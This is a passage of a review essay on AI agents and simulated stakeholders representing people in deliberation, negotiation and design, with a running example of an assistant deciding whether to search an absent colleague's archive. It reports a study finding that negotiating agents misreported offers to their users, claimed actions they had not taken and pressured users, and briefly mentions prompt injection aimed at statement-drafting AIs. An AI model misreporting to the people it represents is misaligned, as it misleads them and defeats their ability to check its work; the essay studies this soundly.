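The first two figures extend the reported effects, 0.36 points for every ten words and 0.34 for each step on a ten-point scale, over the whole range tested. None of the effects is small compared with the 6-point gain from representation. If the effects simply add up, a short, friendly brief without numbers and a long, stubborn one with numbers differ by about 9 points.

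Agents instructed to demand more than their persona wanted did no better than agents that stated the true figures, and in the main experiment they did worse.

### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then preregistered their hypotheses, recruited real people with quotas to match the US population, and analysed the answers of 746 who passed an attention check. Each participant went through three processes in random order, on different topics. In direct discussion, the participant personally argued with four AI agents playing other people. In the pluralistic agents process, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third process, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with AI personas, and wrote the budget alone.

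Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a questionnaire after each process and is the most favourable of three measures. The agents closed about 53 per cent of the gap on the ten-point ratings (0.8 of 1.5 points) and about 40 per cent on the ratings participants gave during the processes.

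The agents did better on fairness. A second questionnaire included questions about whether participants had influenced the outcome and whether the process was free of bias. The agents closed 82 per cent of the gap on this measure, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants' own preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after a discussion among agents. Some of this movement would probably have occurred anyway, because people rarely divide a budget the same way twice, and the study had no group that answered twice without a discussion in between. Participants were asked for their reactions after each round, so they were following the discussion. Someone whose agent deliberates while they are at work has less opportunity to learn from it.

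In this study, "direct discussion" meant talking to AI agents. No process put two real people in the same discussion, so the study examined how it feels to have a representative but did not test whether representatives of real people reach terms those people would accept. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion.

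Participants' satisfaction also doesn't establish that their agents were accurate. They generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said, but an independent test would have compared the agent's arguments with what the person actually argued on the same topic. Perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, so people who would rather speak for themselves apparently weren't just reacting to an agent's mistakes.

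### Correcting a representative on Habermolt

A short experiment gives people little reason to correct an agent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where agents deliberate for their users over weeks, mostly while the users are away. They note that simulated people usually cannot see, sanction or correct the result, and they built the site so that users can do all three.

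On Habermolt, a user talks to an agent, which keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes a short opinion from memory, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. The site then picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs by how many agents prefer each. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them about the topic.

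Users can approve an opinion, edit it, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it. They can also change the rankings and the memory, and the site recalculates the winner after every edit. Because people forget what their agents are doing, the site sends a weekly email. A language model scores the agent's recent actions for the risk of misrepresentation, and the email lists the riskiest first.

Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content or may never have looked, and the designers can't tell which. The lack of a revision is therefore poor evidence that an agent has represented someone well.

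The sample of corrections is tiny, and about half followed an email that pointed users to risky opinions. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one wanted simpler language. The site's instructions may have caused some of these problems. They require an agent to open with a clear claim and forbid it to hedge or present both sides, so the agent was likely to state a user's qualified opinion without the qualifications.

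The rewriting could also fail. One user objected to an argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent's new version conceded the point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction to the memory affects only future opinions. Similar opinions the agent has already written elsewhere stay unchanged unless the user finds them, and a more active agent leaves more of them to find.

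Low and colleagues also compared opinions that agents wrote from memory with opinions they wrote after an interview on the topic. The average similarity score between opinions within a deliberation was 0.745 for those written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview, though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. A likely explanation is that an agent without a specific brief gives the model's usual opinion on the topic.

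This is a serious problem for cases like Chloe's. An assistant most needs an estimate of her answer when something unexpected happens and she can't be reached. But she could hardly have briefed her agent about a situation she didn't foresee, so it would have to argue from general memory. Habermolt's agents may decline to join a deliberation if they have too little information. An agent for Chloe should do the same, but then David's assistant would still have no estimate of her answer.

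The statements that won on Habermolt also tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated how ready the statements were to be put into practice on a five-point scale, where 2 means a direction without specifics, and gave average scores of 2.2 and 1.5. When the researchers had a single model write the most specific position that the majority would support, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges found the result less representative of the agents' views. The discussions about AI swarms may also have produced vague rules, since it is easy to agree on a rule that requires little of anyone.

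### Unequal briefs and unequal agents

If the wording of a brief affects the outcome, people who know how to instruct an agent will get more than people who don't. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found such differences in an experimental market where participants wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The writers' gender and personality helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about either. The study calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a competition with 182,812 negotiations between agents, whose findings also pointed to prompting strategy as a central driver of results.

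Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reached a different conclusion about instructions. In December 2025, the company had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let their agents trade without further human involvement. Employees who asked for hard bargaining did no better once the analysis accounted for their higher asking prices. The test was small, the traders were colleagues, and haggling over a price differs from arguing about a group's budget, but the result suggests that demanding instructions don't always help.

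The choice of model mattered more. In two parallel versions of the market, each employee had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants didn't notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.06 and 4.05, where 4 was exactly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

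This weakens the case for relying on people to correct their AI representatives. Chloe can correct a false statement about her views if she reads it, but she has no reason to complain about a bad deal that looks fair to her.

Defenders can reply that the organiser of a deliberation controls most of these factors and can give everyone the same model, fix the length of messages and rotate the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, a set number of turns to use when it chooses. Agents are harder to equalise in open markets. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews proposals to guarantee everyone a basic agent or to have agents deal only with others of similar ability, and expects no easy solution. It also leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than existing inequalities, some of which agents might reduce. *Agentic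 Inequality* (2025) argues that if agents help people achieve almost any goal, as money does, the distribution of agents becomes a question of justice on Rawls's view.

Human meetings are unequal too, and a quiet person may do better with an agent that gets a turn in every round. But giving every agent the same limits can also be unfair, because someone whose livelihood depends on a decision has good reason to say more and concede less than someone who barely cares.

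Some participants in the 2026 study thought their agent had conceded too much. "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," one wrote, and another complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Others were pleased with how their agent had argued their case, and some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when they had to speak for themselves. Participants with less cooperative agents rated being represented more favourably, relative to direct discussion, so making agents more assertive would partly address the complaint. But if everyone asks for a stubborn agent, nobody gains an advantage and agreement becomes harder.

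People can also try to influence the outcome dishonestly. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which someone writes an opinion so that it works as an instruction to the AI drafting the group's statement. In Anthis and colleagues' study, 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about this general sort of manipulation.

### Deliberating without the person

People are supposed to learn from deliberation, and some change their minds. A representative can revise its argument when it hears a good objection, but the person it speaks for hasn't heard the objection and may not be persuaded. Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether people whose agents deliberate for them change their views. A user might read the winning statement and reconsider, but Habermolt can't distinguish that from a change of mind that had another cause.

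An agent could consult the person it represents along the way and get their approval at the end. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested how this affects negotiations. They ran 11,200 negotiations between pairs of agents, across seven games and eight models. In the control condition, each agent had a written description of what its user wanted. In the other conditions, one agent could talk to its user, played by another language model, and needed that user's consent to a deal.

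The agent's payout rose by 13.7 per cent on average with an active user. When the user gave a proper briefing at the start but only neutral replies afterwards, the gain was 7.0 per cent, about half as much. When the user gave only neutral replies throughout, there was no gain.

The largest gains came in games such as splitting $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two games where both parties could benefit by trading things they valued differently, an active user made no significant difference overall. Involvement seems to have produced tougher bargaining more than better agreements. An absent person may therefore do worse against someone who has time to supervise their agent, although representatives are supposed to help people who lack that time. The simulated users had fixed preferences, so the experiment can't show what happens when people change their minds.

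People want to stay involved even when this lowers their gains. In the bargaining games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser to a delegate that acted for them. Yet only access to delegates raised the overall gains, because people with advisers often changed or ignored good recommendations. The games measured only gains from trade, though, and a person may have reasons for turning down a profitable offer that their briefing left out. The result therefore doesn't show that people should leave the bargaining to their agents.

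Consultation also gives the agent chances to mislead its user. Pan and colleagues found that in 14.3 per cent of the negotiations with a user, agents misreported what had happened, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or pressed the user to decide quickly for no reason. One agent told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. This behaviour wasn't associated with better payouts, and it persisted when the user sent only neutral messages. People who want to check their representative should therefore read the discussion itself rather than the agent's summary, which takes up some of the time they hoped to save.

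## The case for using simulated stakeholders only to find arguments

Suppose a model playing Chloe objects that her archive also holds messages colleagues sent her in confidence. David's assistant can judge that objection on its merits, whether or not the real Chloe would have thought of it. But if the simulated Chloe agrees to the search, her agreement is informative only if the real Chloe would have agreed too. Some researchers therefore want decision-makers to use simulations to find objections, interests and options they have overlooked, not to predict what anyone would accept.

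Using simulated stakeholders only to find arguments needs less justification than using them to establish agreement, because a good objection counts no matter who raises it, while agreement counts only if it comes from the right parties. Mistakes also tend to do less harm. A poor objection wastes the time it takes to reject it, but a mistaken "yes" gives the assistant access to the archive.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) treat finding arguments and simulating a population as separate uses that need separate validation. Their agents failed to reproduce the opinions of a real Korean deliberative panel, but they gave varied reasons on both sides of policy questions, and the number of distinct reasons they gave nearly doubled over a debate.

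The difference in standards affects which faults matter. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) proposed low-effort checks for simulated opinions, such as whether they stay stable after a minor update to the model. None of the 2023 and 2024 models they tested passed every check. Instability is a serious fault in an estimate of what people think, but it may help in a search for arguments if each version of the model produces different ones.

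Some objections depend on who makes them. Anyone can assess whether a search would expose other people's messages, but "I would feel betrayed" is a reason only if someone would feel that way, and its weight depends on how strongly. The assistant can use the simulation to find this objection, but it still needs to ask Chloe whether she would feel betrayed.

### What goes in and what comes out

Rountree and Gastil offer simulated deliberation as a tool for "deliberation-making", not "decision-making". In their staged version, the user supplies a policy question and background information, and the model writes ten personas. The user then asks which critical perspectives are missing and has the model revise the set. The model reshuffles the groups between stages, and the personas must link every pro, con and trade-off to a value they have listed.

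In a trial on mental health in schools, run on GPT-4o, a student persona complained that some counsellors don't understand students' cultures. A teacher persona asked where the information would go if schools began tracking mental health, and a principal persona mentioned students in unsafe homes who don't want their parents involved. An official who had thought only about the number of counsellors could learn from these points even though the speakers were simulated.

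The last prompt has the personas rank the options, which goes beyond finding arguments. An official in a hurry may well read the ranking first. There is little reason to expect that real students and teachers would produce the same ranking.

Rountree and Gastil's example of urgent consultation comes closer to using simulation only to find arguments. A health official facing a new virus has a model simulate a discussion of quarantine, travel limits and vaccination. The official spends an hour editing a five-page summary and sends it to the affected communities for comment, all within 72 hours. People can then point out what the simulation missed, although the summary may keep their attention on what it already includes.

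They also propose letting trainee facilitators practise on simulated discussions, and adding absent viewpoints to low-stakes discussions, for example in a classroom where everyone has a similar background. They reject simulation as a replacement for efforts to reach marginalised communities. They call fully substituting AI for human deliberation an "anti-democratic shortcut", following the political theorist Cristina Lafont.

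### Learning from a simulation's mistakes

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) provides the best evidence that practitioners can use such simulations. The researchers worked for 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team. In their first prototype, 100 agents playing students reacted to a lockdown announcement and spread their interpretations of it online. The team doubted the prototype's value because nobody could compare the messages with what people write in private channels during a real emergency. The researchers switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and which they could watch.

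The early evacuation models were useful because they were too simple. All the agents moved at the same speed, so one team member asked about people with disabilities who might need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate would probably have at least two relatives in the stadium. These experts knew their field well, but such details had rarely come up in interviews. The experts noticed the details when they saw a simulation that lacked them, a reaction that Li and colleagues call the "fix-it" response. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of those attending were family or friends, and the worst crowding was near their seats.

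People looking at the simulation identified both overlooked interests, neither of which the simulated students had raised. The study therefore supports showing a simulation to knowledgeable people and asking what is missing more than it supports the idea that agents will find the gaps by themselves.

The final version of the simulation had about 13,000 agents. A language model handled their decisions and messages, while fixed rules governed their movement. The team judged that the simulation matched an ordinary exit from the stadium, which takes about 20 minutes, and then trusted it enough to use it to explore storms and bomb threats.

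The results influenced real plans. The team had already used recordings of an earlier version of the simulation to train coordinators before the 2025 ceremony. It later added to its standard procedures separate instructions for different kinds of emergency and training for coordinators to direct distant as well as nearby groups when a threat is in one place. A proposal to open an unused exit went to a feasibility review. In the simulated storm, opening that exit cut the time needed to get 80 per cent of people out by 23 per cent.

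That figure is a forecast, so it has to be accurate, which simulations used only to find arguments supposedly don't have to be. The team could compare the model only with routine exits, and the study didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. But people could separately examine the reason given for the forecast, which is that the exit is close to where students and families get in each other's way.

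### Varying who attends a meeting

A decision-maker may also want to know how much a result depends on who attended. Public meetings about transit tend to over-represent older, richer and car-owning residents. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, built a simulation that can repeat a meeting with different participants, which no agency can do with a real one.

The experiment used 64 personas. Each meeting included eight of them, drawn according to one of eight mixes, such as affluent older car owners or residents who depend on buses. A planning agent proposed a set of routes, software calculated costs and coverage, and the personas criticised the plan and voted on it. The agent then revised the plan, for up to eight rounds. Travel demand and the network never changed. In half the runs, a plan also had to pass "governance gates", which required an average vote of at least 0.55 out of 1, no more than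 20 per cent of demand left unserved, and limited differences in service between groups.

Cho and Wu describe their aim as "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism". On two standard test networks, the mix of simulated participants made no statistically significant difference to the plans. This would be reassuring if the personas differed as much as real residents do. But the mix would also make no difference if the model (GPT-4.1-mini) wrote much the same criticisms for a car owner as for a bus rider, and the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

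When the researchers switched off deliberation, every mix led to the same plan, so they conclude that attendance affects the outcome through deliberation. But deliberation with a language model also adds random variation between runs, which alone could explain the small differences between mixes. The gates reduced this variation on the smaller network, but most plans on the larger one failed them.

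Their practical advice goes further than their disclaimer allows. When an agency can't guarantee balanced attendance, they recommend representative synthetic populations as a "conservative safeguard". The representative mix tended to produce smaller gaps in travel costs between groups, though not significantly. Using it as a safeguard means letting personas stand in for absent residents, which requires the personas to be somewhat realistic. A sensitivity test supports a more cautious step. If adding simulated bus riders changes the plan, the agency should ask actual bus riders what they think of it.

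### Conditions for a simulated focus group

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set out when a political party may use simulated focus groups, starting with the party's purpose. A party that wants to understand how voters form and negotiate their views in conversation needs real people, even when little is at stake. A simulation may help with narrower tasks, such as comparing many versions of a message or testing how an opponent might attack one. For those tasks, the requirements get stricter the more damage a wrong result could do.

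| Use of the result | What the simulation needs |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Invented personas are acceptable |
| Reversible choices, such as drafting an FAQ card | Personas based on data about real voters, preferably corrected by real people |
| Paid advertising or targeting | Correction by real people, and live focus groups or experiments before the party acts |

In their illustration, a party simulates swing voters' reactions to three messages, and the simulated voters question the credibility of the most engaging one. Real voters then raise different doubts about it and respond more strongly to another message. The simulation narrows the choice, but the party would have prepared for the wrong criticism if it had relied on the simulation alone.

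Novelli and colleagues also consider simulations poor substitutes for focus groups that aim to discover what matters to participants, which counts directly against the argument-finding view. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, quotes Novelli as saying that language models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers badly. A model may therefore remind a busy official of familiar objections but miss one that hardly anybody has written down. It might well guess that Chloe keeps medical letters in her archive, but it is less likely to guess at an old dispute with a particular colleague.

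### What the list leaves out

*Focus Agent* (2024) found that simulated focus groups expressed opinions similar to those of human participants. But Novelli and colleagues report that the simulated discussions also became repetitive and soon stopped producing new ideas, so running them for longer may add little.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared human book reviews with reviews that models wrote as different personas. Gemini 2.5's reviews touched on 98 per cent of the topics people raised. But all the models covered far fewer whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that reviewers make together. The same gap would matter in privacy disputes, though these are very different from book reviews. A model could list privacy, job security and family illness as separate concerns and still miss the employee who objects to a search but doesn't complain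 because she supports a sick parent and fears losing her job.

Jang and colleagues couldn't test how well their agents find arguments, because the surveys they used record opinions but not the reasons for them. Two benchmarks described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) come closer. OvertonBench uses human judgements to measure how many viewpoints a model represents, and PluralEval checks a model's answers against opinions from real crowd discussions. Neither establishes whether a model can find the objections of the people affected by a particular decision. A benchmark built from discussions also omits the views of people who didn't take part.

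A high coverage score could also be misleading, since a model can raise it by listing more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues for measuring validity alongside coverage. Suppose the affected people have ten objections, and a model lists forty, eight of which match theirs. The model has covered 80 per cent of their objections, but only 20 per cent of its list matches objections they hold.

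When the goal is to find arguments, the other 32 aren't necessarily mistakes, because some may be sound objections that nobody had thought of. But someone still has to assess them all, and may dismiss an important one along with the rest.

Defenders can reply that an incomplete list of objections is better than none, as long as nobody treats it as complete. A decision-maker may act on an objection that the simulation produces, but can't take a missing objection as evidence that nobody holds it. For instance, DeepSeek-R1's output left out the people who had written to Chloe, but that omission wasn't evidence that they had no interests at stake.

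### From an aid to a substitute

Critics who believe that affected people must take part themselves fear that cheap simulations will displace them. Some proposals for modest use give grounds for this fear. Rountree and Gastil reject full substitution but suggest that local governments short of money could run simulations in place of advisory citizens' assemblies. Officials would still make the decision, but without hearing from the citizens.

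Novelli and colleagues expect time pressure to have a similar effect inside political parties. Because a simulation takes hours and a human focus group takes weeks, strategists will tend to choose the simulation. After several campaigns, staff may lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, which they need to notice what a simulation has missed. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas that she worries about politicians using AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflecting it back to the public.

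One reply is that consultation was never likely in many of these cases. While Chloe is unreachable, the alternative to a simulated objection may be no objection at all. Another reply is to use simulations to improve consultation. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) simulates survey participants to find questions that different groups might interpret differently, before real people answer them. An official could similarly use simulated objections to write better questions for the people affected.

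Organisers can also adopt rules. Rountree and Gastil want them to disclose their prompts, how many times they ran the simulation and how they used the results. The number of runs matters because a faction could commission simulations until one gives the result it wants. Novelli and colleagues, who warn of this, propose keeping the team that commissions a simulation separate from the team that interprets it, and giving somebody the power to demand a human focus group. But organisations are most tempted to use simulations when time or money is short, and they can drop these rules for the same reason.

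Even a good list of arguments doesn't settle what David's assistant should do. Someone has to weigh Chloe's privacy against the launch, and David has a stake in the outcome. The assistant may find a way around the conflict in the list, such as asking another recipient of the email thread for a copy. If it doesn't, and nobody impartial has the authority to decide, it would have to follow the rule and leave the archive closed. The team could then lose its bonus even though Chloe would have agreed to the search. Levine and colleagues want the assistant to simulate her answer to prevent losses like that.

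## The case that affected people must take part themselves

Nobody can reach Chloe this week, but her employer could have asked her months ago, before it gave David's assistant access to the company's files. She and her colleagues might have settled who may search an archive in an emergency and whom the assistant should phone first. Many critics of simulated stakeholders care most about this earlier stage, when somebody decides what a system will be able to do. They think the people who will live with the system should help make that decision, and that using a model to predict what they would say doesn't give them a part in it.

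### Participatory and value-sensitive design

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan et al., 2025) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions feared that computers would take over their members' skilled work. The unions set up projects with researchers so that workers could influence how their workplaces adopted computers. Designers had to learn how people did their jobs, workers learned what computers could do, and both considered alternatives instead of treating one system as inevitable.

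*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes participatory design as a method and a political stance. Supporters of participatory design want users to have power over a system and over how designers develop and evaluate it. Employees who can only comment on a finished assistant don't have that power.

Value-sensitive design leaves more of the work and control to the designer. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. One of their projects gave people in windowless offices a large screen with a live view of the plaza outside. The office workers are direct stakeholders. The people in the plaza are indirect stakeholders because the screen shows them to strangers, though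 they don't use it themselves. Chloe is likewise an indirect stakeholder of David's assistant.

Designers then go back and forth between analysing concepts, studying people and examining the technology. For example, researchers studying browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, first used the literature on research ethics to derive five conditions for informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement, which people must be able to withdraw. They then checked the main browsers of 1995 to 1999 against these conditions. Even in 1999, the browsers accepted every cookie by default and didn't explain what harm or benefit a cookie might bring.

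While evaluating the new cookie controls they were building for the Mozilla browser, the researchers added a sixth condition, minimal distraction, which the ethics literature had not supplied. If people face too many requests for consent, they start answering by rote, and then they haven't really consented. A language model can now describe this fatigue because people have written about it, but it doesn't get tired of the pop-ups in a new design.

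| Point in the work | Participatory design | Value-sensitive design |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | Future users help set the aims and compare alternatives | Designers list direct and indirect stakeholders, the values at stake and the conflicts between them |
| Research | Designers and users learn from each other | Designers study how stakeholders rank competing values, and whether they act as they say |
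| Building | Users try prototypes and share the decisions | Designers look for features that support or hinder the values, and build accordingly |
| Evaluation and use | Users help judge the system and negotiate changes to it | Designers test whether the system serves the values and revise it |

A designer who uses the second method also decides who counts. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) notes that everyone on the planet could in theory be an indirect stakeholder, so researchers have to choose, and that their unchecked intuitions have caused severe harm, often to people who were already marginalised. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) gives priority to indirect stakeholders with a lot at stake and to large groups with a moderate amount. By that rule, an analysis of David's assistant should include both Chloe and the many people who have written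 to her, whom DeepSeek-R1 left out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) suggests considering who is missing from design decisions and who is most likely to be harmed, but gives no formula. It recommends involving the most important of these people throughout the design process.

### Simulated users in design work

Finding people, interviewing them and returning with prototypes takes time, and designers have tried simulated users at each step. AI developers also use models to make value judgements that they once collected from people. For example, the training method Constitutional AI has a model judge which answers are harmful, so developers needn't gather new human ratings whenever they change their aims.

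Many designers work with written personas, which can't answer questions. In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi, 2025), eight professional designers worked with "Alice", a GPT-4 persona that spoke as the owner of a farm-to-table restaurant. They interviewed the persona, developed ideas with it and had it evaluate a prototype. They got information and feedback quickly, and some of it inspired new solutions. But they found the persona biased and too optimistic, and they doubted that its answers could be authentic without input from real stakeholders.

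Optimism is a problem in a prototype test because the test is meant to find the prototype's faults. The interviews were also weak because a language model both wrote Alice's biography and played the part, so a designer who asked about a restaurant owner's needs got the model's prediction of them. The study collected the designers' impressions, which can't establish how close those answers came to a real owner's.

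*PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026), a research prototype from Adobe, is meant to solve this by basing personas' answers on evidence. Before each answer, it looks up what real customers have written on social media and elsewhere. It limits the persona to claims these posts support and lists the posts as sources. If it finds too little evidence, the persona declines to answer.

Fourteen experts in design, product management and related fields tried the prototype. One said that testing reactions before building anything "fundamentally changes how fast we can iterate". But the experts worried that a persona's answers might go beyond the evidence behind them, and that it is hard to tell one customer's opinion from a general pattern. They saw the tool as an addition to research with real users. Truss did not check the answers for accuracy, and the experts had helped to develop the prototype, so their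 approval is weak evidence that it works.

The project was only partly participatory design. The experts who would use the tool shaped it over three months, but the customers behind the personas contributed only their old posts.

Brooke (2025), in *Clones in the Machine*, objects to using people's data to copy them as individuals. In one study Brooke discusses, researchers downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 social media users and simulated how misinformation spread among them. The ethics board did not require consent because the posts were public. Brooke replies that cloning a person is different from reading their posts, because a clone acts in their place. A clone built from public posts also misses how differently people express political opinions in private groups. Brooke proposes "dynamic consent", in which researchers would notify people when their data is used, summarise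 the results, and let them withdraw from future studies at any time.

Satisfying Truss's concern for evidence would not answer Brooke's objection. A clone of Chloe based on everything she ever wrote would be better grounded than one based on her job title, but it would also be more intrusive.

### What participants do besides supply data

Agnew and colleagues reviewed sixteen proposals to replace human participants with language models: thirteen papers and technical reports, and three commercial products. Ten were broadly in favour, five were mixed and one was critical. The review covered only proposals that tested or pursued the idea, so this count doesn't measure what researchers in general think.

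Fourteen of the sixteen proposals gave speed and scale as a reason for substitution, making it the most common reason. Eight cited lower costs or less need for human labour, and one of these estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as online workers. Eight cited more diverse data, including data on women, racial minorities and people described as vulnerable. Six cited protecting participants from harm, for example in an experiment on what to say to someone who is suicidal, which researchers could not ethically run on people at risk.

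Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously but think three of them face practical obstacles. Models invent facts and represent minority views poorly. They also miss changes in public opinion after their training, so a model trained before 2018 would have missed the change in social media users' privacy concerns that year. And text cannot replace measures such as reaction times or facial expressions. Saving money on a study is of little use if the answers are wrong, and simulating a minority adds little diversity if the model misrepresents its views.

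They consider protection from harm the only aim still achievable despite these obstacles, and whether simulation achieves it depends on how researchers use the results. If an experiment on a simulated suicidal person produces bad advice and a helpline adopts it, the risk has moved from research participants to callers.

Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that better models might remove these obstacles, so they rest their main case on three values. Two of these, representation and inclusion, come from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation. Representation requires a process to reflect people's interests and respond to them. The proposals Agnew and colleagues reviewed gave the people being simulated no way to correct a model that misrepresented them. Habermolt's users can make such corrections, so this criticism applies less to AI representatives whom people have briefed.

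Including people gives them power. They can withhold their data, leave, complain or resist, and they can go to a regulator or a newspaper if they see something unethical. A language model in their place does none of this, so the developers keep the power that the participants would have had. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling where proposals would simulate marginalised groups for the sake of diversity, since science and technology have a long history of excluding and exploiting them.

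The remaining value that Agnew and colleagues discuss, understanding, concerns research. Suppose a researcher shows someone two web pages and asks which they prefer on a scale from one to seven. The researcher knows what a "two" means partly by imagining being in the participant's position. If an alien wandered into the laboratory, nudged the mouse and registered a two, the researcher couldn't count this as a vote for the first page, because nothing indicates that the alien has preferences at all. A language model is less foreign than an alien, since it learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues think a researcher can't credibly imagine being in its position either.

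This argument seems weaker than the one about power. If a researcher had repeatedly found that a model's answers matched people's, they could learn something about people from the model without trading places with it, just as a meteorologist learns about the weather from a weather model. The researcher would still need people's answers to establish the match and to notice when it no longer held.

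Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that the case for replacing human participants with language models rests on six fallacies. Supporters mistake text prediction for human intelligence, and a model's answers for those of an average person. When the answers match people's, they infer that the model works as people do. They attribute human qualities to software, treat identities as if they fixed what people think, and use models as primary evidence about the human mind. Lin supports using models to simulate roles and thought processes, as long as researchers check the results against data from people.

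For simulated stakeholders, the inference from matching answers is the most important of these. A model may predict Chloe's answers well in ordinary cases, but if it reaches them in a different way than she does, its record is weaker evidence of how well it will predict her in unusual cases, which are the ones the assistant needs a simulation for.

Lin also argues that no efficient algorithm could reproduce human cognition. That claim is about a system that behaves like a human in all circumstances, and predicting whether someone would allow a search of her email is a much narrower task.

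### The political argument

For public decisions, critics have more to say about what people lose. Some are from the organisation behind Polis, an online platform used in policy-making in dozens of countries. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software identifies groups who vote alike and statements that the groups agree on.

In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could use a participant's earlier votes to predict whether they would agree with another statement. Its predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90 per cent chance of agreement, participants agreed about 90 per cent of the time. In most cases, the model was at least 90 per cent confident.

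Despite this result, they reject replacing participants with simulations "on both ethical and performance grounds". The performance objection makes sense because calibration is an average, so predictions can be well calibrated overall and still systematically misrepresent people with unusual combinations of views.

The test also had the model predict votes on statements that people had already written. On Polis, participants themselves supply the statements to be voted on, and the researchers had seen moderators remove reasonable statements that challenged the organisers' framing of the question. Organisers who only simulate votes on their own statements won't face such challenges.

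On ethics, Small and colleagues write that deliberation not only measures opinion but also helps people understand one another, gives them a sense of civic power and brings new leaders forward. They would use predictions to fill in participants' missing votes, with the uncertainty shown, but not to replace participants. They also fear that people could lose faith in deliberation if simulations "designed by a very different population" take over.

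Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suppose that AI agents could represent voters faithfully. They grant that politicians often represent people badly, that faithful agents might do better with less effort from citizens, and that the experiment is worth running. Their doubts concern democracy's other purposes. Taking part in politics may be valuable in itself. People change their views by dealing directly with those who disagree, and the conflict between them brings out information and new proposals. A simple, open procedure also gives the losers a reason to accept the result.

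The point about losers applies more strongly when a language model drafts a compromise than when AI agents only cast votes and a majority decides, because nobody can trace how the model weighed each person's views. Anyone can check a vote count, though a loser may still doubt that every agent voted as its owner would have.

Lazar and Manuali also criticise systems that infer votes from a single survey, because these treat preferences as fixed. They accept that surveying people several times would help, but it would not bring anyone face to face with an opponent.

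They would therefore keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them in what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold their leaders to account. There, models could moderate discussions, rank social media posts in ways that discourage polarisation, or put official documents into plain language. They draw this line because they are concerned with the power of the state. They say that equality and the authorisation of power matter much less when a group decides how a chatbot should talk. An employer's rules about private archives fall between these cases, since employees have to live under them but can leave.

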